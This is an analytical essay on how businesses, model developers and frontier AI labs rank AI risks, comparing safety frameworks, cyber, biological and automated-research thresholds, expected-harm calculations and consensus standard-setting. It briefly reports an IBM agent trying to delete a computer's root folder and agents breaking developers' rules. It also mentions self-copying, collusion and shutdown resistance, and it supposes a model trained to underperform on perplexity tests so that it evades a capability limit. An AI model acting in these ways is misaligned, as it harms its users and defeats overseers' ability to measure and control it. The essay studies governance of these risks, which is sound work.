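A company may not be working on every risk it acknowledges. A lawyer can add a sentence about biased algorithms to an annual report without anyone in the company changing how it builds or buys AI. The companies rarely linked their safeguards to particular risks, so an outsider usually can't tell which acknowledged risks they work on. This is one reason Saeri and colleagues want a standard form of disclosure.

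### What business leaders call relevant

Surveys avoid some of these problems, because a manager who ticks a box doesn't have to worry about investors or lawyers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes a survey of business leaders that Stanford ran with the consultancy McKinsey in 2024 and 2025, covering many industries and several regions but not China. Respondents marked which AI risks their organisation considered relevant and which it was actively mitigating. These are nine of the 15 risks:

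| Risk | Relevant, 2024 | Relevant, 2025 | Actively mitigated, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | 60% | 74% | 71% |
| Cybersecurity | 66% | 72% | 61% |
| Regulatory compliance | 63% | 63% | 53% |
| Personal privacy | 60% | 54% | 44% |
| Infringement of intellectual property | 57% | 51% | 40% |
| Autonomous or unintended actions | not asked | 44% | 29% |
| Equity and fairness | 34% | 30% | 22% |
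| Loss of jobs | 20% | 16% | 11% |
| Physical safety | 6% | 7% | 5% |

Leaders ticked risks from a list, so these figures show how widely they recognise each risk but not how they would rank them. An average across industries also hides specialised concerns. Physical safety matters to only 7% of these organisations, but a hospital or a car maker might well rank it first.

The leaders' answers differ considerably from what large companies publish. Fairness came ninth of 15 in the survey, whereas discrimination was the risk the largest companies acknowledged most. Inaccuracy came first in the survey, but only 18% of the largest companies acknowledged that AI systems might be unreliable, and 16% that they might give false information. The two studies sampled different organisations, and respondents may have read the survey's "equity and fairness" as narrower than discrimination. Even so, a company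 might plausibly promise fairness in public but spend more time on wrong answers, because its staff and customers encounter them every day.

Of the 15 risks, autonomous or unintended actions had the widest gap between recognition and action, with 44% of respondents considering them relevant and 29% working to reduce them. This risk is the closest on the list to the loss of control that safety researchers fear, though most respondents were probably thinking of smaller failures, such as an agent sending an unapproved email. Deployers may therefore share more concerns with safety researchers than their silence about "misalignment" suggests, and both groups might support a clause in a shared standard about stopping unintended actions.

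### What developers write in model cards

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider group of developers. Anyone can upload a model to the Hugging Face website, along with a model card, a short document that describes what the model does and where it may go wrong. The team collected all 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024. Only 14% had a section on risks, and most of those had left the template blank. Just 9,668 cards, about 2% of the total, named a risk.

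The team compared the risks in these cards with those in an earlier version of the MIT database, which covers what researchers have written about, and in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports of harm involving AI. The AI Incident Database contained 869 incidents at the time.

| Type of risk | Developers' model cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | up to 40%, together with the next row | 27% |
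| System failures and limitations | 37% | see above | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers warned mostly about bias and technical faults, such as a model making more mistakes on texts longer than 128 tokens (the pieces of words that a language model processes). Those two categories account for about half of the recorded incidents. Researchers wrote far more about effects on society.

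Malicious use shows the largest gap between model cards and incidents, making up 4% of the risks in the cards and 22% of the incidents. Most of those incidents were fraud, scams or manipulation. In one, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. A developer of a video model had warned that it "outputs realistic faces", which is true, but a bank or website can't tell from that what to guard against.

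Rao and colleagues call this a blind spot, and they may be right, but these percentages aren't enough to show it. Most of the models on Hugging Face process language, and the developer of a program that sorts customer reviews has no reason to warn about deepfakes. A fairer test would compare the cards for video and voice models with the incidents that such models cause. News reports also favour sudden harms to identifiable people. They may miss a slow loss of privacy or jobs, which could be why researchers' concerns about society look out of proportion to the incidents.

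Copying also affects the results, because the comparison counts every mention of a risk, including duplicates. A warning that thousands of people copied from one popular model counts thousands of times. Across all cards, 96% of risk sections were exact duplicates, so the percentages partly reflect which models people chose to adapt.

The cards also date from July 2024 or earlier, before companies widely used AI agents that can act on their own. The mix of risks was already changing. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of risks about malicious use rose fourfold and the share about privacy and security rose sixfold, though from very low levels, while the share about misinformation fell by two-thirds.

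### How 25 developers in Europe ranked privacy risks

People in similar jobs might agree more about a single kind of risk. In *We are not Future-ready*, Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people in Europe who build AI systems or integrate them into other products. In the interviews, held between June and August 2024, each developer ranked five privacy risks by how urgently they should be addressed.

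| Privacy risk | Ranked first by | Ranked last by | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse through harmful applications, such as deepfakes | 7 | 5 | 2.72 |
| Poor management of data | 7 | 4 | 2.76 |
| Models memorising and leaking data | 7 | 6 | 3.00 |
| Unintended use of people's prompts and data | 3 | 6 | 3.24 |
| Attacks that extract or infer private data | 1 | 4 | 3.28 |

Klymenko and colleagues report little consensus but see a clear top three, because three risks took 21 of the 25 first places. The rankings may show less agreement than that suggests. Their Kendall's W, which would be 1 if everyone agreed, is only 0.03, and 25 people ranking the risks at random would average 0.04. No risk took more first places than leakage, or more last places.

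Some of this disagreement is probably only apparent. The interviewers wanted the developers to speak freely, so they didn't specify whether to judge the risks to users, developers or businesses, or in what setting. One developer said outside attacks were a serious problem for public systems but "not a big issue" in the more controlled settings where they had worked.

The developers also used "urgent" in different ways. Five of them ranked data management highly because mistakes there cause other problems later, such as leaks. One ranked it last because they thought companies already know how to manage data. All six could still agree about how much harm bad data management does, because the one who ranked it last was judging how much of the problem remains unsolved.

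Developers also gave a risk higher priority if there had been a recent incident or if they believed the harm would be accidental, which some considered worse than deliberate harm. They gave it lower priority if only a skilled attacker could cause it. Their priorities also depended on their jobs, and one pointed out that people at different levels of a company have different priorities. A standards committee could remove some of these differences by saying whose risk it means and whether existing safeguards count, but it would still have to decide whether an accident is worse than an attack.

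### What moved a risk up the list at IBM

*The Perils of Agency* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2026) examines how such choices are made at IBM. The researchers interviewed 35 developers, each from a different product team building AI agents. Each developer ranked five risks, drawn at random from those they had called relevant, and explained the order. Because the lists differed, the study doesn't show which risk IBM's developers put first overall, but it is good evidence of how they decide.

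| Reason to give a risk priority | Developers | Obstacle to working on it | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent would do its task badly | 14 | Engineering cost | 22 |
| Users would stop trusting or using it | 13 | Somebody else owned the problem | 15 |
| It could fail badly once in use | 12 | The safeguard would weaken the agent | 12 |
| It could break a law or regulation | 11 | Other business priorities | 10 |
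| It affected clients or business goals | 9 | Lack of time | 9 |

These numbers count the people who raised each point in an interview, and others may have agreed without mentioning it. Still, all five reasons for giving a risk priority are closely connected to the success of the product. A developer whose agent answered questions about credit cards gave high priority to the risk of invented answers because a mistake could cost customers a lot of money. Another gave higher priority to leaks of personal data to outside tools because clients always ask about them. A third postponed work on the risk that an agent might exploit users' trust, saying it was "much longer along the road map, not right now".

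Developers also ranked risks lower when they thought their systems could already handle them. One was less worried about an agent inventing commands because the team's agents no longer did so, especially with larger models. Another ranked leaks of confidential data highly because nobody fully understood how to prevent them. Some of the European developers made a similar point about existing solutions. A developer's list is therefore a guide to the remaining work, and a risk near the bottom could be very harmful but well controlled.

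Lee and colleagues found that broader harms, such as job losses, came after risks to the product and the business. IBM's public documents give a different impression. Saeri and colleagues quote a paper from its AI Ethics Board that warns that agents could displace jobs and weaken people's ability to think and choose for themselves. A company can have an ethics board that writes about society and engineers who fix products without contradicting itself. But the engineers decide much of what gets built, and a company that supports a clause on social harms in a standards committee may have few people working on those harms.

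Some risks that worry safety researchers were also on the engineers' lists, because they had become product faults. Eight of the 35 were concerned about agents breaking the rules developers had set. One developer's agent alarmed the company's security team by trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which holds all its other files. Engineers have good reason to prevent this even if they have no view about human extinction.

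The IBM developers often made their agents safer by making them less independent, for example by asking a person to approve an action, removing access to tools or replacing the agent's own plan with fixed steps. But one of them said that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Two developers could agree that an unsupervised agent is dangerous and still disagree about how much usefulness to give up, especially if a competitor sells an agent with fewer limits.

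Divided ownership caused a different kind of problem at IBM, where one team's agent depended on another team's tool. The tool had a security weakness, but the team that built it had other priorities, so the first team had to work around the weakness. The same thing could easily happen between a developer and a hospital, which can't see each other's code or give each other instructions.

Outside rules can change these priorities. Eleven of the IBM developers gave a risk more weight because of the legal or financial consequences of breaking regulations, and some mentioned the EU's AI Act and its data protection law. In the survey that Stanford HAI reports, 60% of organisations said the data protection law influenced their decisions about responsible AI, and 43% said the same of the AI Act. Voluntary standards had some influence too, with 36% naming an ISO/IEC standard for managing AI and 33%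 naming NIST's framework. Developers' priorities affect what a committee can agree on, but a standard that clients or regulators take seriously can also lead developers to give a risk higher priority.

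## Risks and thresholds in frontier developers' own safety policies

The largest companies hardly mention misalignment or dangerous capabilities in their public documents, but both are central to the safety frameworks that frontier developers publish. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, developers promised to write these frameworks. The main promise, quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), was to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". Each company decides where to set its own thresholds.

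Safety frameworks are better evidence of agreement than annual reports because, besides acknowledging a risk, a developer has to set a threshold, choose how to test for it and decide what happens when a model crosses it. Two developers can agree on the risk and still disagree about any of these steps.

### Which risks the frameworks cover

Anthropic and OpenAI each have two frameworks, one voluntary and one that explains how the company meets legal requirements such as California's law on frontier AI. The voluntary ones are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The other two are the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published before the California law took effect in January 2026, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The table compares these four with Google DeepMind's voluntary framework.

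| Framework | Biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattack | Automated AI research | Loss of control | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, voluntary (version 3.4, July 2026) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, voluntary (version 2, April 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under research | No |
| Google DeepMind, voluntary (version 3.0, September 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
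| Anthropic, legal (from January 2026) | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| OpenAI, legal (May 2026) | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Yes |

All five frameworks cover biological and chemical weapons, and all but Anthropic's voluntary policy cover cyberattacks. The three voluntary frameworks also cover automated AI research. The frameworks differ more on nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI's voluntary framework lists them as a subject for research, while both legal frameworks group them with biological and chemical weapons.

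Other developers' 2025 policies varied more. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, while xAI's *Risk Management Framework* covered those risks and loss of control. In China, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested models for every risk in the table. It also tested whether they would copy themselves or collude with one another.

Developers revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions of its voluntary policy between February and July 2026 and still listed version 3.4 as the latest when it updated its policy page on 2 December. OpenAI's voluntary framework is much older. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework because a new model, Astra, had come close to the highest cyber threshold.

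### Why a framework leaves out a risk

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, wrote in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) that every member has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Anthropic, a founding member, dropped cyberattacks from its voluntary policy that same month, but the forum's statement can still be true because Anthropic's legal framework covers cyberattacks.

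OpenAI has published its criteria for deciding which risks to track most closely. A risk must be plausible, measurable and severe. A severe risk is one that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The risk must also be new, meaning that people could not have caused the same harm with the tools of about 2021, and its effects must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

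Discrimination would usually fail this test. A biased hiring system could keep thousands of people out of work without killing anyone or doing damage on that scale. Most general-purpose developers acknowledge discrimination in other public documents, but these frameworks exclude it by design. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they address less extreme harms elsewhere.

A risk must be measurable to make the list, so one that nobody knows how to test for can be left out. OpenAI treats a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown as a research category, partly because it has not yet worked out well enough how this would cause harm. Someone whose greatest fear is losing control of AI could accept that reasoning and still want a safeguard now.

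OpenAI's treatment of manipulation shows how much a document's purpose affects which risks it covers. OpenAI's first framework had a category for persuasion, which the company dropped in version 2 because it did not meet the criteria. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing and replied that the need for a response from society does not relieve OpenAI of responsibility. A year later, OpenAI included harmful manipulation in its legal framework, which OpenAI (2026) said shows how its practices match emerging legal requirements, including the EU's code of practice. OpenAI could do this without changing its mind about persuasion because it needed the category for a different reason.

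### What twelve frameworks have in common

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies. Anterola and colleagues summarise its counts:

| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Ways of holding the company to account | 12 of 12 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 of 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 of 12 |
| How often to test models | 9 of 12 |
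| Conditions for halting development | 8 of 12 |

A third of these policies set no condition under which the developer would stop building a model. A quarter had no capability threshold, though some of those developers may define their limits by harm instead. The comparison includes version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from before the company's February 2026 rewrite.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

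A low score doesn't show that a company's models are dangerous. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contained each commitment, and they warn that this is weak evidence of how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. The benchmark is also demanding, and one of the team led the earlier work it comes from.

For each criterion, Stelling and colleagues took the best score any company achieved, then combined those scores to see what a company would score if it copied its rivals' best practices.

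| Part of the framework | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

Governance has the largest gap, and companies could close much of it without changing their views on any risk. For example, Anthropic describes a senior officer responsible for its policy, and another company could appoint one. Risk analysis is harder to improve by copying other companies, because even the best practices combined reach only 39%. This looks more like a problem no company has solved than a disagreement between them.

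All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining how much risk they will accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Companies that do define their terms define them differently. OpenAI's "severe harm" starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, whereas Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Each company could therefore keep its promise to prevent the worst harms while tolerating a harm that the other had promised to prevent.

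### Three approaches to cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues compared the cyber thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind:

| Developer | What triggers the threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | The model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
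| Google DeepMind | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | No threshold |

OpenAI's thresholds depend on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depend on how much harm would follow. A model that can break into ordinary company networks by itself may meet OpenAI's High threshold because of that ability alone. If criminals already have cheap tools that work nearly as well, the same model may not meet Google DeepMind's threshold, because it would add little to the harm they already do.

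Capability thresholds are easier to test than thresholds based on harm. A developer can test a model's abilities in a laboratory, but it can't test how many criminals will use the model or how quickly defenders will repair their software. However, thresholds based on harm directly address what people want to prevent, while a capability threshold can restrict a model that would hardly make the world more dangerous.

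Anthropic listed destructive cyberattacks in version 2.2 of its policy but wrote that the threshold and the necessary safeguards were "not clear at present". It removed the category in version 3.0 without settling the question, and version 3.4 still has no cyber threshold.

These differences began to matter in practice in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that by 1 September the company had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI must halt development at this level until it has specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI said that Astra required stronger safeguards, and Constantin reported that the company's new monitoring added about 20% to computing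 costs.

OpenAI decided for itself that Astra had crossed its cyber threshold and which safeguards would be enough. An identical model at Anthropic would have crossed no cyber threshold in that company's voluntary policy. At Google DeepMind, the outcome would have depended on an estimate of expected harm.

### Expected harm as a common unit

Anterola and colleagues propose translating these different thresholds into expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply three quantities:

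Expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They calculate this with and without the AI model, subtract one from the other, and add up the results for all types of attack. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Attempts per year | Probability of success | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 1,000 | 5% | $2 million | $100 million |
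| With the model | 1,500 | 6% | $2 million | $180 million |

The model adds $80 million of expected harm a year. A company with a limit of $100 million would release it, but one with a limit of $50 million would not. They agree about every fact in the table and disagree only about how much harm to accept.

They could also disagree about the facts. If one company's experts estimated that attackers would succeed 7% of the time with the model, rather than 6%, expected harm would rise to $210 million and the added harm to $110 million. Even the more permissive company would then refuse to release it. The decision would depend on a difference of one percentage point that nobody could easily check before release.

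The estimated harm also depends on how a developer releases a model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for a model that anyone can use through the developer's servers. If the developer gave access only to vetted customers and this cut exposure to a quarter, the added harm would fall from $80 million to $20 million, and both companies could release the model. If anyone could download the model and remove its safeguards, the factor might exceed 1. At 1.5, the added harm would be $120 million, and neither company could release the model.

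This approach helps separate disagreements that evidence could settle from disagreements about how much harm is acceptable, but it can't supply the evidence. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported just $16.6 billion in American losses to the FBI in 2024, so the choice of baseline matters a great deal.

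They then applied the method to models about as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview (April 2026). To keep added harm below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows, which implies that public access would add roughly $67 billion of harm a year. With the lowest baseline in the interval, added harm from public access would be about $13 billion a year, and the developer could allow about 7.5% of public-access exposure.

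Anterola and colleagues chose many of the other inputs themselves and describe the percentages as illustrative. They also compare a yearly total with a $1 billion benchmark from California's law, which applies it to a single incident. Their firmest result is therefore a crude one, that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion in harm anywhere in the baseline's range. That result still depends on their assumptions about how much the model helps attackers.

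### A minimum cyber threshold

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold that doesn't depend on these dollar figures. Developers would test each model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and add extra safeguards once the model could complete the whole attack at a rate distinguishable from zero. Companies could still set stricter thresholds.

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both released in April 2026, were the first models to complete the attack. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview in three of ten in an early evaluation and six of ten in a later one. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, got through 16 steps on average but never finished in ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues argue that a threshold between never succeeding and sometimes succeeding is easier to defend than one at, say, 5%, because nobody has to justify the number.

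They also want to prevent one lucky run from deciding the outcome. Their solution is to calculate a confidence interval for the success rate and trigger the threshold only if its lower end is above zero. But with the method they chose, Clopper–Pearson, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, so one lucky run in ten would still trigger the threshold. A committee could fix this by requiring the lower end to exceed a small positive number, but its members would then have to agree on that number.

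A dangerous model can also go undetected in ten attempts. A model that completes the attack 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten. More attempts would make this less likely. So would a larger computing budget, because models succeed more often when they can work for longer. For this reason, Anterola and colleagues want the budget and the number of attempts fixed in advance. Otherwise, a developer could make a model look safer by giving it less time.

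Even with a shared test, thresholds for more severe risks would be hard to align. Anterola and colleagues consider OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold similar enough to combine, since both concern large attacks on defended targets. They don't think a common Critical threshold is achievable yet, because neither of the other companies has an equivalent to OpenAI's.

### Why biological risk has no number

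The companies' wording is most similar on biological weapons. OpenAI's High threshold covers a model that meaningfully helps people with basic technical training create known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's first threshold covers a model that significantly helps people with a similar background make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

The higher thresholds differ more. Anthropic's threshold covers a model that could replace one of the world's few hundred leading specialists in a well-funded team trying to develop a new weapon with consequences at least comparable to COVID-19's. OpenAI's covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can fully engineer a biological threat without human intervention. If a model reaches OpenAI's threshold, the company's framework requires a halt until suitable safeguards exist. Anthropic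 plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers on detecting such threats. It recommends stronger measures for the whole industry but doesn't promise to adopt them alone.

Anterola and colleagues tried to convert the biological thresholds into expected harm but found too little evidence to support a number. Very few people have attempted a mass biological attack, so there is little basis for estimating the number of attempts or the chance of success. The harm from one success could range from a handful of deaths to millions. Cybercriminals, by contrast, attack constantly, so researchers can roughly estimate how often they try and how much harm a successful attack does.

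Suppose, using invented figures, that one expert expects an attempt every ten years, with a 1% chance of success and 1,000 deaths if it succeeds. A second expects an attempt every year, with a 10% chance of success and a million deaths. The first therefore expects an average of one death a year and the second 100,000. A limit of 100 deaths a year would permit the model on the first estimate and prohibit it on the second, and neither expert would have much evidence that the other is wrong.

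Researchers can test a whole cyberattack repeatedly on a simulated network without hurting anyone. They can't safely do the same with a biological attack, so they test parts of the process, such as whether a model can answer laboratory questions. Companies can agree that helping a novice make a weapon is unacceptable without knowing how much added danger a particular test score indicates.

### When automated research becomes dangerous

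Automated AI research is the third risk that all three companies track. Anthropic and OpenAI both worry that AI could speed up its own development so much that safeguards can't keep pace, but they set their thresholds at very different speeds.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI, "Critical" |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | Twice the normal rate | Five times the 2024 rate, sustained for several months |
| Alternative trigger | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost | A superhuman AI research scientist |
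| Can an expected speed-up count? | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Consequence | More monitoring, security work, alignment tests and published risk reports | Halt development until adequate safeguards exist |

Anthropic gives an example of doubling. If models normally improve ninefold in a year by some measure of computing power and efficiency, doubling that rate would produce two years' progress in one, an 81-fold improvement. Five times the normal rate would produce about a 59,000-fold improvement in a year. The comparison is rough because the two companies use different baselines, but Anthropic's threshold would clearly be reached much earlier.

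OpenAI's threshold takes effect later than Anthropic's but requires more of the company, at least on paper. A developer that wanted to look cautious could point to either an early trigger or a strict consequence. A shared standard would have to specify both a trigger and a consequence, and combining Anthropic's trigger with OpenAI's consequence would produce a rule that neither company has adopted.

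*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since determined, in a securities filing of 10 November 2026, that it has reached its own threshold. The company based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had published its assessment that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the filing is about where the company's research is heading and the earlier assessment is about a single model.

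OpenAI could have reported, on the same evidence, that its models had not reached its Critical threshold. An outsider comparing the two announcements might conclude that Anthropic's models were more dangerous, when the main difference was how each company defined its threshold.

Even one company has struggled to keep its definition stable. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that doubling the rate of AI progress does not mean doubling researchers' productivity. It revised the threshold again in July, so that it is not met if AI tools make progress twice as fast as it would otherwise be but shortages of computing power cancel out the gain and overall progress stays level. Anthropic explains that the threshold should capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and admits that this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

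Anterola and colleagues are more optimistic about a common rule here than for biology. They propose measuring the normal trend in AI progress and treating the threshold as crossed when a model breaks that trend. This avoids estimating the harm, but it gives little warning because a developer can only observe a break in the trend after progress has accelerated.

### Rules that depend on competitors

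A developer may also relax its safeguards in response to a rival's actions. Under a marginal-risk clause, it counts only the risk its model adds beyond that of models other developers have already released. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

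In the earlier example, suppose the company with the $100 million limit releases its model, which adds $80 million of expected harm. The company with the $50 million limit has been holding back a similar model. Because attackers can now use the first model, releasing the second might add only $10 million of expected harm. That is within the stricter limit, so the second company can release its model too.

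The looser limit therefore determines the outcome at both companies. If ten more companies each add $10 million in the same way, the total reaches $190 million without any company exceeding its own limit. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken collectively over time.

There is also a reasonable case for such clauses. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. It gave up that approach in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful developer would fall behind in safety research. It did not justify the change by claiming that the dangers had turned out smaller than expected.

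Some promises in Anthropic's replacement depend on its competitors' behaviour. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads in developing highly capable models, meaning those past the threshold for automated AI research, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the relevant competitors have strong safety measures, it will match or exceed them, and delay if necessary. If one competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay. These promises matter more now that the company says it has met the automated research threshold.

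These commitments will still be hard to enforce. Anthropic has to act only if it has strong evidence about its competitors, and it admits that it often won't have enough information to know whether a scenario applies. If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the company must explain how its rivals compare, and its board and the trust that helps oversee it must approve the risk report. These requirements make the company's reasoning more visible but don't limit the risk.

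In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, is concerned that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, though, it considers honesty about constraints better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow in practice. Google DeepMind says it expects its own framework to protect society effectively only if other relevant organisations provide similar protection. All three companies therefore have a reason to want a common minimum standard, even where they disagree about particular risks.

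### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements of progress and shared procedures for reporting incidents. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before continuing.

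They suggested tracking progress partly with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

Perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If a model gives the two correct tokens in a short text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, their product is 1/16 and its square root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. A better model might give both tokens a probability of 1/2, which lowers the perplexity to 2. A perfect predictor would score 1.

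Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. It is attractive to companies that disagree about risk because they can all measure it on the same text, even though one may fear biological weapons and another automated research. They would still have to agree on which text to use. They would also need a common unit, because models split words into tokens differently.

However, perplexity can miss much of a model's capability. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for completing tasks, such as fixing a program or solving a math problem. This can make the model much better at those tasks without making it much better at predicting ordinary text.

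Developers could still build dangerous models under a perplexity limit by changing how they train them. Suppose more training on text would push a model past the limit. The developer could instead use reinforcement learning to teach the model to find software vulnerabilities, which would barely change its perplexity but make it far more useful to an attacker. A developer could also train a model to do badly at predicting the text used to measure perplexity, while keeping its other abilities.

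These problems would matter less if perplexity were not the only measure. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of the proposal, OpenAI wants to use it alongside other tests. Those tests could detect a model that had become good at hacking without predicting text better. But developers would have to choose which abilities to test, and a company most worried about biological weapons might want different tests from one most worried about automated research.

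The first check that OpenAI proposes would examine whether people can reliably monitor what a model does, which matters for almost every risk in the frameworks. Its proposal does not specify what level would trigger the check or what a developer would have to do to pass.

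## How disagreement on priorities narrows a consensus standard

A frontier developer can set its own thresholds without a rival's consent, but members of a standards committee must agree, or at least every important group must stop objecting. The members also have limited time and money, so they must choose among risks that they all accept as real.

Writing a standard is slow. *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2009) reports that the IEC took an average of 87 months per standard in 1991, though by 1999 it was finishing a fifth of its standards in under three years. Members pay for their own staff and travel, so committees tend to fill with companies that have a particular outcome to defend.

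Compliance budgets also limit what a standard can include. A company with $30 million a year to spend can afford one $20 million safeguard but not two, so it may oppose a clause it considers worthwhile if paying for it would take money from one it considers more important. Members are likely to favor different safeguards, judging by the Delphi panel's scattered votes.

A determined minority can then delay a clause by objecting at every meeting. Farrell and Simcoe quote a 2004 account of this problem at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. According to that account, the IETF had no effective way to deal with people who were holding up progress and still give a fair hearing to those with a genuine reason to reopen a decision.

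### A worked example with two companies

Suppose two companies run AI agents that handle payments, and criminals who learn to hijack one company's agents would soon attack the other's. A committee considers a clause that requires both companies to join a warning system, which is useless with only one member. Joining would cost each company $20 million a year and halve the yearly chance of an attack that would cost each of them $10 billion. These figures are invented.

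Company A puts the yearly chance of an attack at 1%. Halving it removes half a percentage point, which is worth $50 million a year, so A expects to be $30 million better off. Company B puts the chance at 0.1%. The same calculation gives a benefit of $5 million, so B expects to be $15 million worse off, and the clause won't be adopted if both companies must agree to it.

Both companies take the attack seriously. They agree that it could happen and on what it would cost, and B would join if the system cost less than $5 million a year.

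The system pays for itself if the yearly chance is above 0.4%, because half of 0.4% of $10 billion is $20 million. The companies can therefore agree on the clause without agreeing on the probability, as long as their estimates fall on the same side of 0.4%. If A had said 10% and B had said 1%, both would have voted for it despite their tenfold disagreement.

The committee might also keep the clause by weakening it. Suppose a simpler system costs $2 million a year and cuts the chance of an attack by a quarter. That reduction is worth $25 million to A and $2.5 million to B, so both gain and the clause passes. But if A is right about the danger, the yearly chance of an attack falls only to 0.75%, instead of the 0.5% the full system would have achieved.

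If no cheaper version exists, the committee can still finish its document in several ways:

| Outcome | What happens to the warning system |
|---|---|
| Omission | The standard doesn't mention it. |
| Vague wording | Companies must take "appropriate measures" to share warnings. A thinks this means joining the system, and B thinks an occasional phone call is enough. |
| Process requirement | Each company must estimate the risk and record its decision. B records 0.1% and decides not to join. |
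| Delay | The committee leaves the clause for the next edition, five years later. By their own estimates, this costs A $150 million and saves B $75 million. |
| Rival standards | A and companies that share its view write a stricter standard elsewhere. |

Under all five outcomes, B can carry on much as it would have without the clause, so it has little reason to compromise. Rival standards also let companies choose among them. Farrell and Simcoe describe a model by Lerner and Tirole in which companies choose the friendliest standards body whose approval will still convince customers.

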